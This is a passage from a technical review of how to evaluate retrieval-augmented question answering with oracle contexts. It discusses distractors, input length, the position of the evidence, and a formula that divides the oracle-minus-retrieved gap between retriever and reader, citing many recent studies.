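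Oh and Thorne found that some distractors helped, because FiD answered certain questions correctly only after they added a passage without the answer. With real search results, whether FiD answered correctly also depended on how many passages it received. Given DPR's top 100 passages, it answered 52.5% of questions correctly, but it answered 62.3% correctly with at least one cut-off between 1 and 100 passages. Part of that difference must be luck, since the model had up to a hundred chances at each question for the higher figure.

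Distractors also hurt performance on multi-hop questions. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki, 2025) used Flan-T5-XL, an older Google model, as the reader on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions need two, three or four passages. Adding one distractor to a complete set of gold passages reduced performance by more than 26% on two-hop questions, 13.5% on three-hop and 14.4% on four-hop.

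They also simulated an ideal retriever, which returns the gold passages first and fills any remaining places with distractors. The reader scored 48.1% exact match with five passages for every question, and 56.4% with exactly as many passages as each question needed. Every question had all its evidence in both conditions, so adding one to three distractors lowered the score by about eight points. Their results for two, three and four passages are harder to interpret. The score with two passages was 47.5%, for example, but this setting withholds evidence from every three-hop and four-hop question.

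Iratni and colleagues also tested an ideal reranker, which moved any gold passages among a real retriever's top five results to the front. A classifier decided how many passages to keep. Exact match on MuSiQue was 21.6% with this setup, 17.7% when the reader got all five passages, and 53.5% with the ideal retriever and the same classifier. The paper reports both tests as oracle studies, but the ideal reranker's score is not an oracle score in the sense used here, because a reranker cannot supply a passage that the retriever missed.

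### Competition at a fixed length

Each added passage makes the input longer and may also compete with the evidence. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by keeping the input at 20 passages of 50 words each. One was an excerpt containing the answer to a SQuAD question. In the hard condition, the other 19 were top BM25 results. In the control condition, the researchers kept four of those and replaced the other 15 with passages that BM25 had ranked much lower. They excluded any distractor that contained the answer string.

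| Input | Phi-2, exact match | Phi-2, F1 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact match | Qwen2.5-1.5B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold alone | 52.5% | 0.704 | 51.5% | 0.683 |
| Gold and 19 hard distractors | 24.5% | 0.459 | 22.0% | 0.387 |
| Gold, 4 hard and 15 weak distractors | 30.5% | 0.516 | 26.5% | 0.455 |

Competition has an effect separate from length and the number of passages, at least for these two small models. If it didn't, the last two rows would be the same. Phi-2 gained 6.0 points of exact match from the swap (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 11.0). Qwen's gain of 4.5 points in exact match could be chance, but its gain in F1 is unlikely to be.

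The size of that effect is much less certain. The swap restored only 6 of the 28 points that Phi-2 had lost, but we can't attribute all of the other 22 to length, because four strong competitors remained. Some of the loss may also reflect how Phi-2 worded its answers. With 19 hard distractors, its output contained the reference answer for 70% of questions but matched it exactly for only 24.5%. When Repantis and colleagues used 80-word excerpts, Qwen's gain in exact match disappeared and its gain in F1 shrank from 0.068 to 0.020.

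Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured the effect of raising the share of hard distractors from 0 to 100%. They placed a gold passage among BM25 results that lacked the answer and filled the rest of the context with either random Wikipedia passages or a repeated sentence about green grass and blue sky. They fixed the total length at values from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove distractors that gave the answer in other words, which a string filter would miss.

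For their smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, at 4,000 tokens, accuracy on Natural Questions was 57.5% when all the distractors were hard, 67.0% when 20% were hard and the rest random, and 75.0% when all were random. Replacing four-fifths of the hard distractors with random ones therefore recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. The swap by Repantis and colleagues also left about a fifth of the hard distractors in place, so if Phi-2 and Qwen behave similarly, it revealed roughly half of the competition effect.

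In long inputs, the first few hard distractors matter even more. With 128,000-token inputs made up mostly of the repeated sentence, Llama-3.1-8B scored 87.0% with no hard distractors, 72.5% when 10% of the distractors were hard, and 62.0% when all of them were. The first 10% caused 58% of the total drop.

Gao and colleagues explain this pattern by attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights the tokens in its input when it produces the next one. The weights add up to 1, so text that attracts more weight leaves less for the evidence. If a share p of the distractor text is hard, the weight on the gold passage is

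weight on gold = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here a is the pull that the distractor text would have if it were all weak, b is its pull if it were all hard, and c is the pull of everything else, such as the question. Both a and b are proportional to the length of the distractor text and depend exponentially on how close its attention scores come to those of the gold passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, hard distractors scored 5.83 higher than weak ones on average, so a hard token has e^5.83, or about 340, times the pull of a weak one. When a tenth of the distractor text is hard, that tenth receives 34/(34 + 0.9), or about 97%, of the attention that goes to distractors. Adding more hard text makes the evidence harder to find, but most of the harm comes from the first tenth.

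However, accuracy fell far less than the formula's attention weight, and at 4,000 tokens the first tenth did not lower this model's accuracy (89.0% without hard distractors and 89.5% with them). *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026), which measured attention and errors in the same trials, offers a possible reason. Qwen2.5-1.5B made few additional errors until its attention on the evidence had fallen to about 0.35, roughly half the level in a short input. Below that, errors rose steeply.

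Liu used a much simpler task, in which the model had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and repeat the number. With neutral filler, such as random words or numbers, four of the five models stayed at 97–100% accuracy, one of them up to 32,000 tokens. That model's accuracy fell to 11–21% at 8,000 tokens and above when the filler was other sentences about secret codes.

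Those low scores exaggerate the effect of ordinary distractors. Some filler sentences gave a different code for the same river, and nothing in the text showed which code was correct. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 25–52% with at least one such contradiction and 97–100% with none, even though the filler had the same form as the evidence. This is a good reason to check an oracle context for contradictions, such as an outdated page that names a former office-holder, before attributing a wrong answer to the reader.

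### Length without competition

Gao and colleagues' scores for Llama-3.1-8B, each based on 200 questions, also allow a comparison across lengths. The two runs of the all-hard condition differed by up to 2.5 points, so small differences mean little.

| What surrounds the gold passage | Natural Questions, 4,000 tokens | Natural Questions, 128,000 tokens | HotpotQA, 4,000 tokens | HotpotQA, 128,000 tokens |
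|---|---|---|---|---|
| A repeated sentence | 89.0% | 87.0% | 86.5% | 70.0% |
| Random Wikipedia passages | 88.5% | 82.5% | 80.0% | 49.0% |
| Hard distractors only | 82.5–85.0% | 62.0–62.5% | 67.0% | 48.0% |

On Natural Questions, where one passage is enough, adding 128,000 tokens of repeated filler barely lowered scores. On the multi-hop questions of HotpotQA, the same filler lowered scores by 16.5 points, and random passages lowered them almost as much as hard ones. Length seems to matter more when the reader has to combine facts than when it has to find one.

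In a separate test, Gao and colleagues started with a 131,000-token input and removed hard distractors in one run and random ones in the other, leaving all the hard distractors in place in the second run. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both runs until about 47,000 tokens remained. Removing the hard distractors became clearly better only when almost none were left. A system that filters its search results may therefore improve mainly because the input is shorter, so the improvement doesn't show that the filter found the misleading passages.

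*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim for an effect of length alone. The researchers split short problems into evidence and a question, put filler between them, and checked separately whether the model could recite both parts word for word. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B could recite both parts for 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, even at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%.

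To remove any distraction, they replaced the essays with whitespace. In another test, they hid the filler from the model but kept the distance between evidence and question the same. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama's MMLU accuracy was 21.1 points lower than with none.

Liu reproduced the effect of hidden filler but disputes that length causes it. In the secret-code task, 32,000 tokens of visible filler did not lower the score, while hiding the same filler lowered it by 46 points. Hiding text leaves long gaps in the position numbers that the model receives, and such gaps don't occur in training. Whitespace is also a poor substitute for neutral text. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text, 53.9% when that text was hidden and 36.0% with whitespace. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond that length, so the two studies don't show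 how much of the loss at 30,000 tokens is due to length. The result with essays is the strongest evidence for an effect of length, because essays are ordinary text, though they may also distract the model.

Stronger models were mostly less affected. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU and Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9. The exception was a Claude model from the same period, which fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected format.

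Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy that can serve as a diagnostic. They had the model copy out the relevant text and then answer from that copy in a new, short prompt. Mistral-7B improved from 35.5% to 66.7% on school maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays, and GPT-4o from 68.4% to 72.4% on questions over many documents at 32,000 tokens. If a reader fails on a long input but succeeds from its own extract, then evidently it can find and understand the evidence, but the long input stops it from using that evidence.

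### Where the passage goes

Position became a standard concern after Nelson Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that language models use information better when it is at the start or end of their input than when it is in the middle. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues point out in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) that such tests usually move one relevant passage around among irrelevant ones, which isn't what a retriever produces.

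They first repeated that kind of test with five passages and Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy was 80.8% with the relevant passage first, 79.2% with it in the middle and 82.7% with it last. Then they replaced one of the weak distractors with a hard one, defined as a passage that, shown alone, makes the model more than 80% likely to answer rather than decline. This lowered accuracy by about six points on average, more than any change of position did. A hard distractor did more harm when it came last, which was also where the model made best use of the relevant passage.

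Cuconasu and colleagues tried several ways of ordering the top five results from a real retriever, including one that put the highest-ranked passages in the model's favoured positions, and none was significantly better than shuffling. They attribute this to the best-ranked results containing both the evidence and the most misleading passages, so that any ordering that favours the evidence also favours those passages. Over 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten results from dense retrievers, and the retrievers that found more evidence also returned more misleading passages.

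An oracle test should still randomise the position of the gold passage, as Jiang and colleagues did.

### Do newer models have the same trouble?

Most of these readers are small or several years old. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) includes some larger ones that reason at length before answering. It tests models on 11 benchmarks in their usual form and again with added distractors. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3% without distractors, 85.0% with a random document and 37.4% with a hard distractor, which resembles the question. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the scores were 85.0%, 74.0% and 64.3%. The two models scored nearly the same without distractors, but Gemini scored 27 points lower with the hard distractor, even though it had lost less accuracy with the random document.

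The results also depend heavily on the questions. On SealQA, another question-answering benchmark, the hard distractor lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by less than two points. A language model had written the hard distractors from the benchmark questions, and text made for a question may be more misleading than anything a search would return. The 50-point loss on MuSiQue therefore shows that a large loss is possible, but it is less useful as an estimate of the loss in ordinary use.

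*Narrative World Model* (Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent reader, Claude Opus 4.8, on long fiction. Each of its 176 questions, such as how an early event looks different after a later confession, needs evidence from at least two chapters of a serialised book. Opus answered all 176 correctly when given only the chapters with the evidence, typically about 14,000 characters in total. It answered 150 (85.2%) correctly when given every chapter up to that point in the story, typically about 80,000 tokens. The paper's own retrieval system did about as well (89.8%) with far less text.

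The perfect score partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions. Opus 4.8 vetted the questions as well as answering them, and the researchers dropped or flagged those it judged incorrect, which favours questions that Opus can answer. Scoring was also lenient, since an answer needed only half of the reference's main words. Neither point explains why Opus missed 26 questions when given the full text, because the questions and the scoring were the same. The extra chapters add length and also contain many earlier situations involving the same characters, so the experiment can't show whether the length or the competing material caused the errors.

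A long document is a useful test only if it contains other text that resembles or contradicts the evidence. *Beyond the Needle's Illusion* (2026) reports that modern long-context models can reach top scores on "needle in a haystack" tests, which hide one fact in unrelated text. Its own tests use similar and conflicting evidence in collections of up to 326 million tokens. It identifies telling similar evidence apart as the main obstacle, a greater one than length.

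### Matching the input to the question

The right oracle input depends on what the tester wants to learn.

| Research question | What the reader should receive |
|---|---|
| Can the reader get the answer from the evidence at all? | The gold passages alone |
| Does similar text mislead it? | The gold passages with hard distractors, and again with equally many weak ones of the same length |
| Does length hurt it? | The gold passages in visible, neutral text at several lengths |
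| What would this system gain if its retriever never missed? | The retriever's actual results, with any missing gold passages added |
| Could the whole document replace retrieval? | The full document, compared with the retriever's results and with the gold passages alone |

To estimate the gain from a retriever that never misses, the tester should add each missing gold passage in place of the lowest-ranked non-gold result. This keeps the number of passages the same as in normal use, so the change in score comes from the evidence rather than the input length. The tester can then run the same questions with only the gold passages to measure how much accuracy the reader loses when the other passages are present, which better recall would not recover.

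## How is the loss divided between the retriever and the reader?

The oracle gap, O − R, combines two losses. The first comes from questions where the retriever misses the evidence. The second comes from questions where the retriever finds the evidence, but the reader uses it less well among the other retrieved passages than in the oracle context. A tester can measure the losses separately by running every question with both the oracle and the retrieved context and recording whether the retriever found the evidence.

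### Splitting the gap

Let r be the share of questions whose evidence the retriever found. Let a₁ be the reader's accuracy on those questions when it sees the retriever's passages, and a₀ its accuracy on the remaining questions. The retrieved-context score is then a weighted average:

R = r·a₁ + (1 − r)·a₀

In the oracle condition every question comes with its evidence, but the tester can keep the same two groups of questions apart. If the reader's oracle accuracy is o₁ on the questions whose evidence the retriever found and o₀ on those whose evidence it missed, then

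O = r·o₁ + (1 − r)·o₀

and subtracting R gives

O − R = (1 − r)(o₀ − a₀) + r(o₁ − a₁)

The part with 1 − r is the missing-evidence loss. The part with r is the usage loss, which arises when the evidence was in the input but the reader did less with it. Here are both for an invented system tested on 1,000 questions:

| | Questions | Right with retrieved passages | Right with oracle context | Difference |
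|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence retrieved (r = 0.70) | 700 | 560 (a₁ = 80%) | 623 (o₁ = 89%) | 63 |
| Evidence missed | 300 | 60 (a₀ = 20%) | 237 (o₀ = 79%) | 177 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 620 (R = 62%) | 860 (O = 86%) | 240 |

Of the 24-point gap, 17.7 points come from missing evidence and 6.3 from poorer use of evidence that was present. The system's other 14 points of error are residual error outside the gap.

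The retriever contributes to the 6.3-point usage loss as well as the 17.7-point loss, because it returns the distractors that make its output harder to read. A retriever that returned fewer distractors could reduce the usage loss without any change to the reader.

The missing-evidence loss also combines two effects, because switching a missed question to the oracle context adds the evidence but removes the passages the retriever returned. Adding the gold passage to the retriever's actual results, as described above, separates them. Suppose the reader then answers 210 of the 300 missed questions correctly. Adding the evidence accounts for 150 of the answers gained with the oracle context, and removing the other passages accounts for the remaining 27. Perfect recall would therefore raise this system's accuracy by 15 points. The other 9 points of the gap (2.7 from the missed questions and 6.3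 from the others) come from the effect of the other retrieved passages on the reader.

The labels on the retrieved passages affect how the gap is split but not its total size. Kochergin and Konovalov found many contexts that contained the answer but no gold document. The formula counts these questions as missed even though the evidence was retrieved, which raises a₀ and shifts part of the usage loss into the missing-evidence loss. For multi-hop questions, r should count only those for which the retriever found all the needed passages. If it includes questions with only one of two needed passages, errors caused by the missing passage are counted against the reader.

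### Why a₁ is not enough

The oracle run is needed because a₁ can differ from the score the system would reach if its retriever never missed. In the example, a₁ is 80%, but the system would reach 77%, because the reader gets 560 of the 700 questions right and only 210 of the other 300 once the tester has added their evidence.

The estimate is too high because questions that are easy for the retriever may also be easy for the reader. Words shared by the question and the passage, for instance, help both. In the example, the reader's oracle accuracy was 89% on the questions the retriever had succeeded on and 79% on those it had missed, even though the reader was given the same kind of context for both.

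*PRISM* (2025), which describes a retrieval system for multi-hop questions, offers some evidence that retrieval errors and wrong answers are linked. It compared the types of question behind each and found broadly similar distributions. The most common type in both groups was "bridge" questions, which lead from one fact to the next, on HotpotQA, and questions that combine several relations on 2Wiki. However, a type can be the most common in both groups simply because the dataset contains so many questions of that type. On a third dataset, MultiHopRAG, retrieval was weakest on questions that need an inference, but these made up only 9.7% of the wrong answers.

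*π-CoT* (2025) gives actual error rates. In this method, a language model turns the question into a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, and the system then extracts facts from passages for the program to use. The program fails if it calls for a kind of fact that the system hasn't supplied. This is how often that happened:

| Gold passages | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
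| Missed | 56% | 70% | 53% |
| Retrieved | 12% | 17% | 34% |

When the gold passages were retrieved, the failure was two to three times as common on MuSiQue as on the other datasets. The paper attributes MuSiQue's high rate both to harder retrieval and to the difficulty of turning the passages into usable facts. So a dataset that is harder for the retriever can also be harder for the reader, though this is weaker evidence that the same is true of individual questions within a dataset.

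This kind of selection effect can lower a₁ when the retriever improves. Suppose a better retriever finds the evidence for 150 more of the 1,000 questions, and the reader answers 100 of these harder questions correctly, up from 30. R rises from 62% to 69%, but a₁ falls from 80% to 660/850, or 77.6%, even though the reader is the same and does no worse on any question.

The difference a₁ − a₀ doesn't reliably measure how much the evidence helps either, because it compares different questions. In the example it is 60 points, close to the 59 points that the oracle context added on the missed questions, but only because two errors nearly cancel. The distractors lower a₁ by 9 points relative to o₁, and the missed questions are 10 points harder. If the reader got only half of the missed questions right with the oracle context, the missing-evidence loss would be 9 points instead of 17.7, but a₁ and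 a₀ would stay the same.

This is why both conditions have to use the same questions. Pairing them also exposes changes that cancel out in the totals. A net gain of 240 answers could mean that 280 became right and 40 became wrong. Those 40 are worth reading, since the retriever may have returned something useful that the oracle context lacks. Comparing each question with itself also reduces the influence of chance. With these numbers, the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points, compared with 1.9 for two separate sets of 1,000 questions.

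### Counting errors

Many papers divide the errors between the retriever and the reader without an oracle run, by checking whether the evidence was in the input for each wrong answer. In the example, the evidence was missing for 240 of the system's 380 wrong answers, so this method would attribute 63% of the errors to the retriever. But the reader still gets 63 of those 240 questions wrong with the oracle context, so supplying the evidence removes only 177 errors, or 47% of the total.

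*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was missing at least one necessary paragraph in 63% of its errors on MuSiQue. On HotpotQA, the share was 53% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 37% for Haiku. Because the models select which paragraphs to read, such differences reflect their selections as well as the questions. These counts don't show how many errors the missing text caused, so the paper then supplies the omitted paragraphs to find out.

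When an answer has more than one fault, the count for each cause also depends on the order of the checks. *π-CoT* reports that failure to extract a fact from a retrieved gold passage explained 0.4% of the errors on 2Wiki when each wrong answer was assigned only to the first cause found. When this failure was checked for on its own, it appeared in 36.4% of the errors. Nearly all of these answers also had a fault that came earlier in the list, so fixing the earlier fault might still have left the answer wrong.

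Some errors come from neither the retriever nor the reader. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) tested a second round of retrieval on two kinds of failure. When the needed passage had been missing, accuracy rose by 8.6% with one method and by 25.3% with another that reranked the passages. When the system already had the gold passage but the passage lacked the needed fact, accuracy hardly changed (−0.5%). The researchers searched every passage containing the answer string and found none that stated the fact. An error count would attribute these cases to the reader because the gold passage was present. In the formula, they lower o₁ and a₁ by about the same amount, so they mostly add to the residual error and barely change the gap.

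### RAGGED: three of the four accuracies

In *RAGGED*, Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether the gold passage was retrieved, as the formula requires. They paired two retrievers, BM25 and the neural retriever ColBERT, with readers released between 2022 and 2024, including Google's Flan models, Meta's Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku. If the gold passage was retrieved, they ran the reader with all the retrieved passages, with only the gold passages among them, and with no passages. If it was missing, they ran the reader with the retrieved passages and with none.

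This design provides a₁, o₁ and a₀, but not o₀, because the readers never received gold passages for the questions the retriever had missed. Such data are therefore enough to calculate the usage loss but not the missing-evidence loss, which people usually want to know before they spend money on a better retriever.

The value of a₀ varied a great deal between readers. Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy on Natural Questions questions for which ColBERT's top five passages included part of the right Wikipedia page but not the gold paragraph. It averaged 20% for the Flan models, 10% for GPT-3.5, 8% for Llama 2, 4% for Llama 3 and 3% for Claude Haiku. They suggest that Flan was better at using keywords in these passages as clues. Some of Flan's correct answers may also have come from other paragraphs of the right page that contained the answer but were not marked as gold.

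Recall depended just as much on whether paragraphs or pages were counted. ColBERT's recall at 5 on Natural Questions was 25.7% for gold paragraphs and 54.4% for gold pages. Using the page figure as r would put many questions in the "evidence retrieved" group even though the reader never received their evidence.

Hsia and colleagues also compared the two retrievers directly. If a₁ and a₀ stay the same, R rises by the increase in r times (a₁ − a₀), so R can never rise by more than recall does.

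| Dataset | ColBERT's advantage in recall | Average gain in reader score, five passages |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 19 points | 9 points |
| HotpotQA | 15 points | 4 points |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | under 1 point | 4 points |

They concluded from the small gain on HotpotQA that the difficulty lay more in the reader's multi-hop reasoning than in retrieval. That may be right, but their recall measure is the share of needed passages found, so a retriever can raise it by finding one passage of a pair more often, which still leaves the reader unable to answer.

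The BioASQ result exceeds the limit, so a₁ or a₀ must have changed along with the retriever. Hsia and colleagues describe the result as a small retrieval gain amplified in a specialised field. Given the formula, another possibility is that ColBERT's passages were more useful in ways the gold labels didn't record.

### The closed-book floor

Neither R nor the oracle gap takes account of what the reader already knew. These are the readers' exact-match scores on Natural Questions from Hsia and colleagues, with no passage and with ColBERT's first result:

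| Reader | No passage | One retrieved passage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XXL | 16.7% | 33.8% | 17.1 points |
| Flan-UL2 | 23.7% | 35.0% | 11.3 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.5% | 29.2% | 7.7 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 34.1% | 35.6% | 1.5 points |

Flan-T5 XXL and Llama 2 70B score less than two points apart when given the passage, but retrieval doubled one model's score and barely improved the other's.

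A system can do worse with retrieval than closed-book, so the closed-book score isn't a strict floor. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, almost all the readers did worse with retrieved passages that lacked the gold one than with no passages, although the Flan models did better. Bad passages therefore cause part of the missing-evidence loss. Suppose that, on the questions the retriever missed, the reader in the running example answers 20% correctly with the retrieved passages but would answer 23% correctly from memory. Then bad passages cause 0.9 of the 17.7 points lost, which the system could avoid by giving the reader no passages when its search fails. In the published version of *RAGGED*, Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) warn that poor retrieval settings can make a system less reliable than closed-book answering, and they identify the reader's tolerance of irrelevant text as the main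 influence on how stable its scores are.

To take the floor into account, one can measure how far the retrieved-context score gets from the closed-book score to the oracle score:

(R − C) / (O − C)

The ratio is 0 if the retrieved passages add nothing and 1 if they help as much as the oracle context. With C = 0.30, the running example gives 0.32/0.56, or 0.57. The right passages could add 56 points to the reader's score without passages, and the system achieves 57% of that gain. It loses 32% of that gain to missing evidence and 11% to poorer use of the evidence it has.

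All three scores are necessary. Haizhou Xia, who proposes the ratio as a diagnostic in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, shows why with two examples. If two systems both score 60% with their passages, but one scores 10% without them and the other 50%, the first has gained 50 points and the second only 10. If two systems both gain 30 points, but the oracle context would have added 40 points for one and 80 for the other, the first has done better, with a ratio of 0.75 compared with 0.375.

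The ratio is unstable when its denominator is small. For the scores from Pandey given earlier (C = 18.5%, R about 15.5%, O about 22.7%), it is about −0.7. The minus sign is meaningful, since retrieval made that small model worse, but the size is not, because an oracle score one point lower would make it −0.9. The denominator can also combine gains and losses that partly cancel. Of the questions the model couldn't answer unaided, it answered 14.6% correctly with the oracle passage, which is worth about 12 points over the whole set. The net gain was only about 4 points, so the passages must have made the model lose about 8 points on questions it had answered correctly without them.

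### Four matched conditions

Xia ran five open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters, all much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, in four conditions:

- the question alone
- the question and the whole text
- the question and three chunks of that text, chosen by keyword matching
- the question and only the passages marked as evidence

The questions, answer format, decoding settings and scoring stayed the same. Five models each answered 200 synthetic questions about invented facts, 200 questions from HotpotQA and 500 from 2Wiki under four conditions, producing 18,000 answers. Xia scored them by F1, allowing for some differences in format.

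Xia treats the ratio as invalid unless O is greater than C. Without that rule, the ratio can be nonsensical. In the HotpotQA groups that did not meet this condition, Qwen3-14B averaged 0.742 with no passages (C), 0.703 with the oracle context (O) and 0.825 with retrieved passages. Retrieved passages gave the best result, but the ratio would be 0.083/−0.039, or about −2.1.

Xia sorted the questions into groups by characteristics such as their type, calculated the ratio for each group, cut off values below 0 or above 1, and averaged the valid groups. Nearly every synthetic group was valid. On HotpotQA, 9 or 10 of the 38 groups were invalid for each of the three main models, and all the invalid groups contained comparison questions, which ask the model to choose between two things. A model can often guess the answer to such questions. The models' closed-book F1 was 0.70 to 0.78 in the invalid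 groups, compared with 0.24 to 0.30 on all HotpotQA questions.

These groups were also tiny. The nine invalid ones for Qwen2.5-14B contained 13 questions in total, so one lucky guess could decide whether a group counted. With 500 HotpotQA questions, only 3 to 8 of 46 groups were invalid. Dropping groups by their results also removes those where the oracle score was low by chance and keeps those where it was high, which exaggerates O − C and tends to lower the ratio.

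The filter's effect can be checked by calculating the ratio once from each model's overall scores, where O is well above C and no filter is needed. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-14B's ratio is then 0.94 with the whole text and 0.66 with retrieved chunks, close to Xia's 0.91 and 0.64. The ratios for the other two main models are also within about 0.04 of Xia's, so the filter did not create the results below.

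| Model | Synthetic, whole text | Synthetic, retrieved | HotpotQA, whole text | HotpotQA, retrieved | 2Wiki, whole text | 2Wiki, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
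| Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

All five models did far better with retrieval than with the whole text on the synthetic questions, and clearly worse on the real ones. The plain F1 scores have the same pattern. For example, Qwen2.5-14B scored 14.3 points higher on HotpotQA with the whole text than with retrieved chunks (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 20.2).

The two-part formula explains how both can happen. The whole text always includes the evidence, so r is 1 and any shortfall from the oracle score is usage loss. The retrieved chunks are short and easy to read, but they may lack evidence. On HotpotQA, the three chunks contained 63% of the needed passages and included the complete set for 54% of questions. On 2Wiki, they included the complete set for 37%. Evidence for the synthetic questions was much easier to find, so the models received it without the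 surrounding text.

Better retrieval reduced the difference on real questions. With 16 chunks chosen by combined keyword and vector search, the share of HotpotQA questions with complete evidence rose to about 80%. Qwen2.5-14B's ratio rose from 0.64 to 0.76, still below its 0.91 with the whole text. On 2Wiki, 16 chunks from vector search brought Gemma3-12B to 0.36, almost level with its 0.37 for the whole text. But about half of the passages retrieved in these settings were distractors, compared with under a tenth for three chunks chosen by keyword. The larger searches reduced the missing-evidence loss but probably added to the usage loss.

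Xia also had a program label each failure by comparing the passages the model cited with the marked evidence. The labels support the same conclusion, with many more HotpotQA failures labeled as failures to find evidence when the models had only retrieved chunks. But they are poor evidence about individual errors. In a check of 300 failures, the program's label matched the final human label for 154. The program attributed 74 failures to combining the evidence, while the human annotators attributed 16 to that. Differences in score between conditions are a sounder basis for dividing the loss.

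### The fall with length

In a separate test of 3,200 synthetic questions, Xia varied text length and the position of the evidence. The ratio for the whole text fell steeply.

| Length of text | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 8,000 tokens | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 16,000 tokens | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 32,000 tokens | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

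With retrieved chunks, the ratio stayed at about 1.00 for the Qwen models and 0.84 for Gemma at every length. Xia interprets the results as the models losing the ability to use evidence in long inputs, especially evidence near the beginning. At 32,000 tokens, the ratio was 1.00 for both Qwen models and 0.75 for Gemma when the evidence was in the last tenth of the text. It was 0.43 to 0.50 when the evidence was in the tenth before that, and at most 0.11 when it was anywhere earlier.

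These numbers also closely match what we would expect if the software passed on only about the last 4,800 tokens of each text. The models would then see all of a 4,000-token text, 60% of an 8,000-token text, 30% of a 16,000-token text and 15% of a 32,000-token text. In the longest texts, they would see only the last tenth and the second half of the tenth before it. Xia set the models' input limit to 32,768 tokens and left the longest texts out of the main comparison to avoid cutting them off, so this would have to be an undetected fault. But some of the synthetic texts had no similar distractors, and other studies have found that small models can pick a fact out of neutral text of this length. The two Qwen models also got about 76% exact match on whole texts in another of Xia's synthetic tests, which used the same four lengths, while their ratio in this test averaged about 0.51.

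The fall is weak evidence about how well the models read until someone confirms that they received the full texts. The same doubt applies to the synthetic whole-text results in the main comparison, which used texts of up to 16,000 tokens from the same generator. It matters less for HotpotQA, because that dataset normally supplies only ten paragraphs per question and the models did well with the whole text.

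### Is the closed-book score a fair floor?

The ratio is valid only if the closed-book condition differs from the others solely in its lack of evidence. Many systems cannot meet this requirement because their prompt instructs the reader to answer only from the context. That instruction makes no sense without a context, so the tester has to replace it, and the change in score then reflects both the missing passages and the new instruction.

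*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) shows how much a reader's score without relevant evidence can depend on the prompt. The reader was a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the 37 distinct questions concerned well-known facts. In the closed-book condition, with no context and an instruction to use its own knowledge, it answered correctly in 83.7% of 147 runs. When it was given three true but irrelevant passages and the usual instruction to answer only from the context, it declined to answer every time and so scored zero. Fasolino acknowledges that the closed-book condition is not strictly matched because its instruction was different.

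In the running example, replacing the floor of 0.30 with zero raises the ratio from 0.57 to 0.72, though the system is the same. The choice of floor hardly matters for Xia's synthetic questions, because the models scored almost nothing without evidence. It does matter for HotpotQA, where a floor of zero would raise Qwen2.5-14B's overall ratio for retrieved chunks from 0.66 to 0.77.

When one reader answers the same questions from two different inputs, the choice of floor can't change which input scores higher, as long as O stays above C, because both ratios use the same C and O. Xia's finding that the whole text beat retrieved chunks on HotpotQA therefore doesn't depend on the floor. Comparisons between readers or datasets are less reliable, because one reader may follow a strict instruction while another ignores it and answers from memory.

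The right floor depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer deciding whether to add retrieval should compare it with the best closed-book prompt, since that is what the system would use without retrieval. If the system must answer only from its documents, irrelevant passages under the normal instruction are a better control for measuring how much the evidence contributes. If the system may use both its documents and the model's own knowledge, a single instruction that permits both can be used in every condition, which removes the mismatch between instructions.

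A strict instruction changes the oracle gap as well as the floor. If the reader in the running example declined to answer whenever its evidence was missing, a₀ would fall from 20% to zero. The missing-evidence loss would grow from 17.7 to 23.7 points with the same retriever, and R would drop from 62% to 56%. Some of those points might be worth losing, because the reader would also refuse the 240 questions it previously answered wrongly. Accuracy doesn't reflect this benefit because it counts refusals as errors.

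## How large is the gap between oracle and retrieved context?

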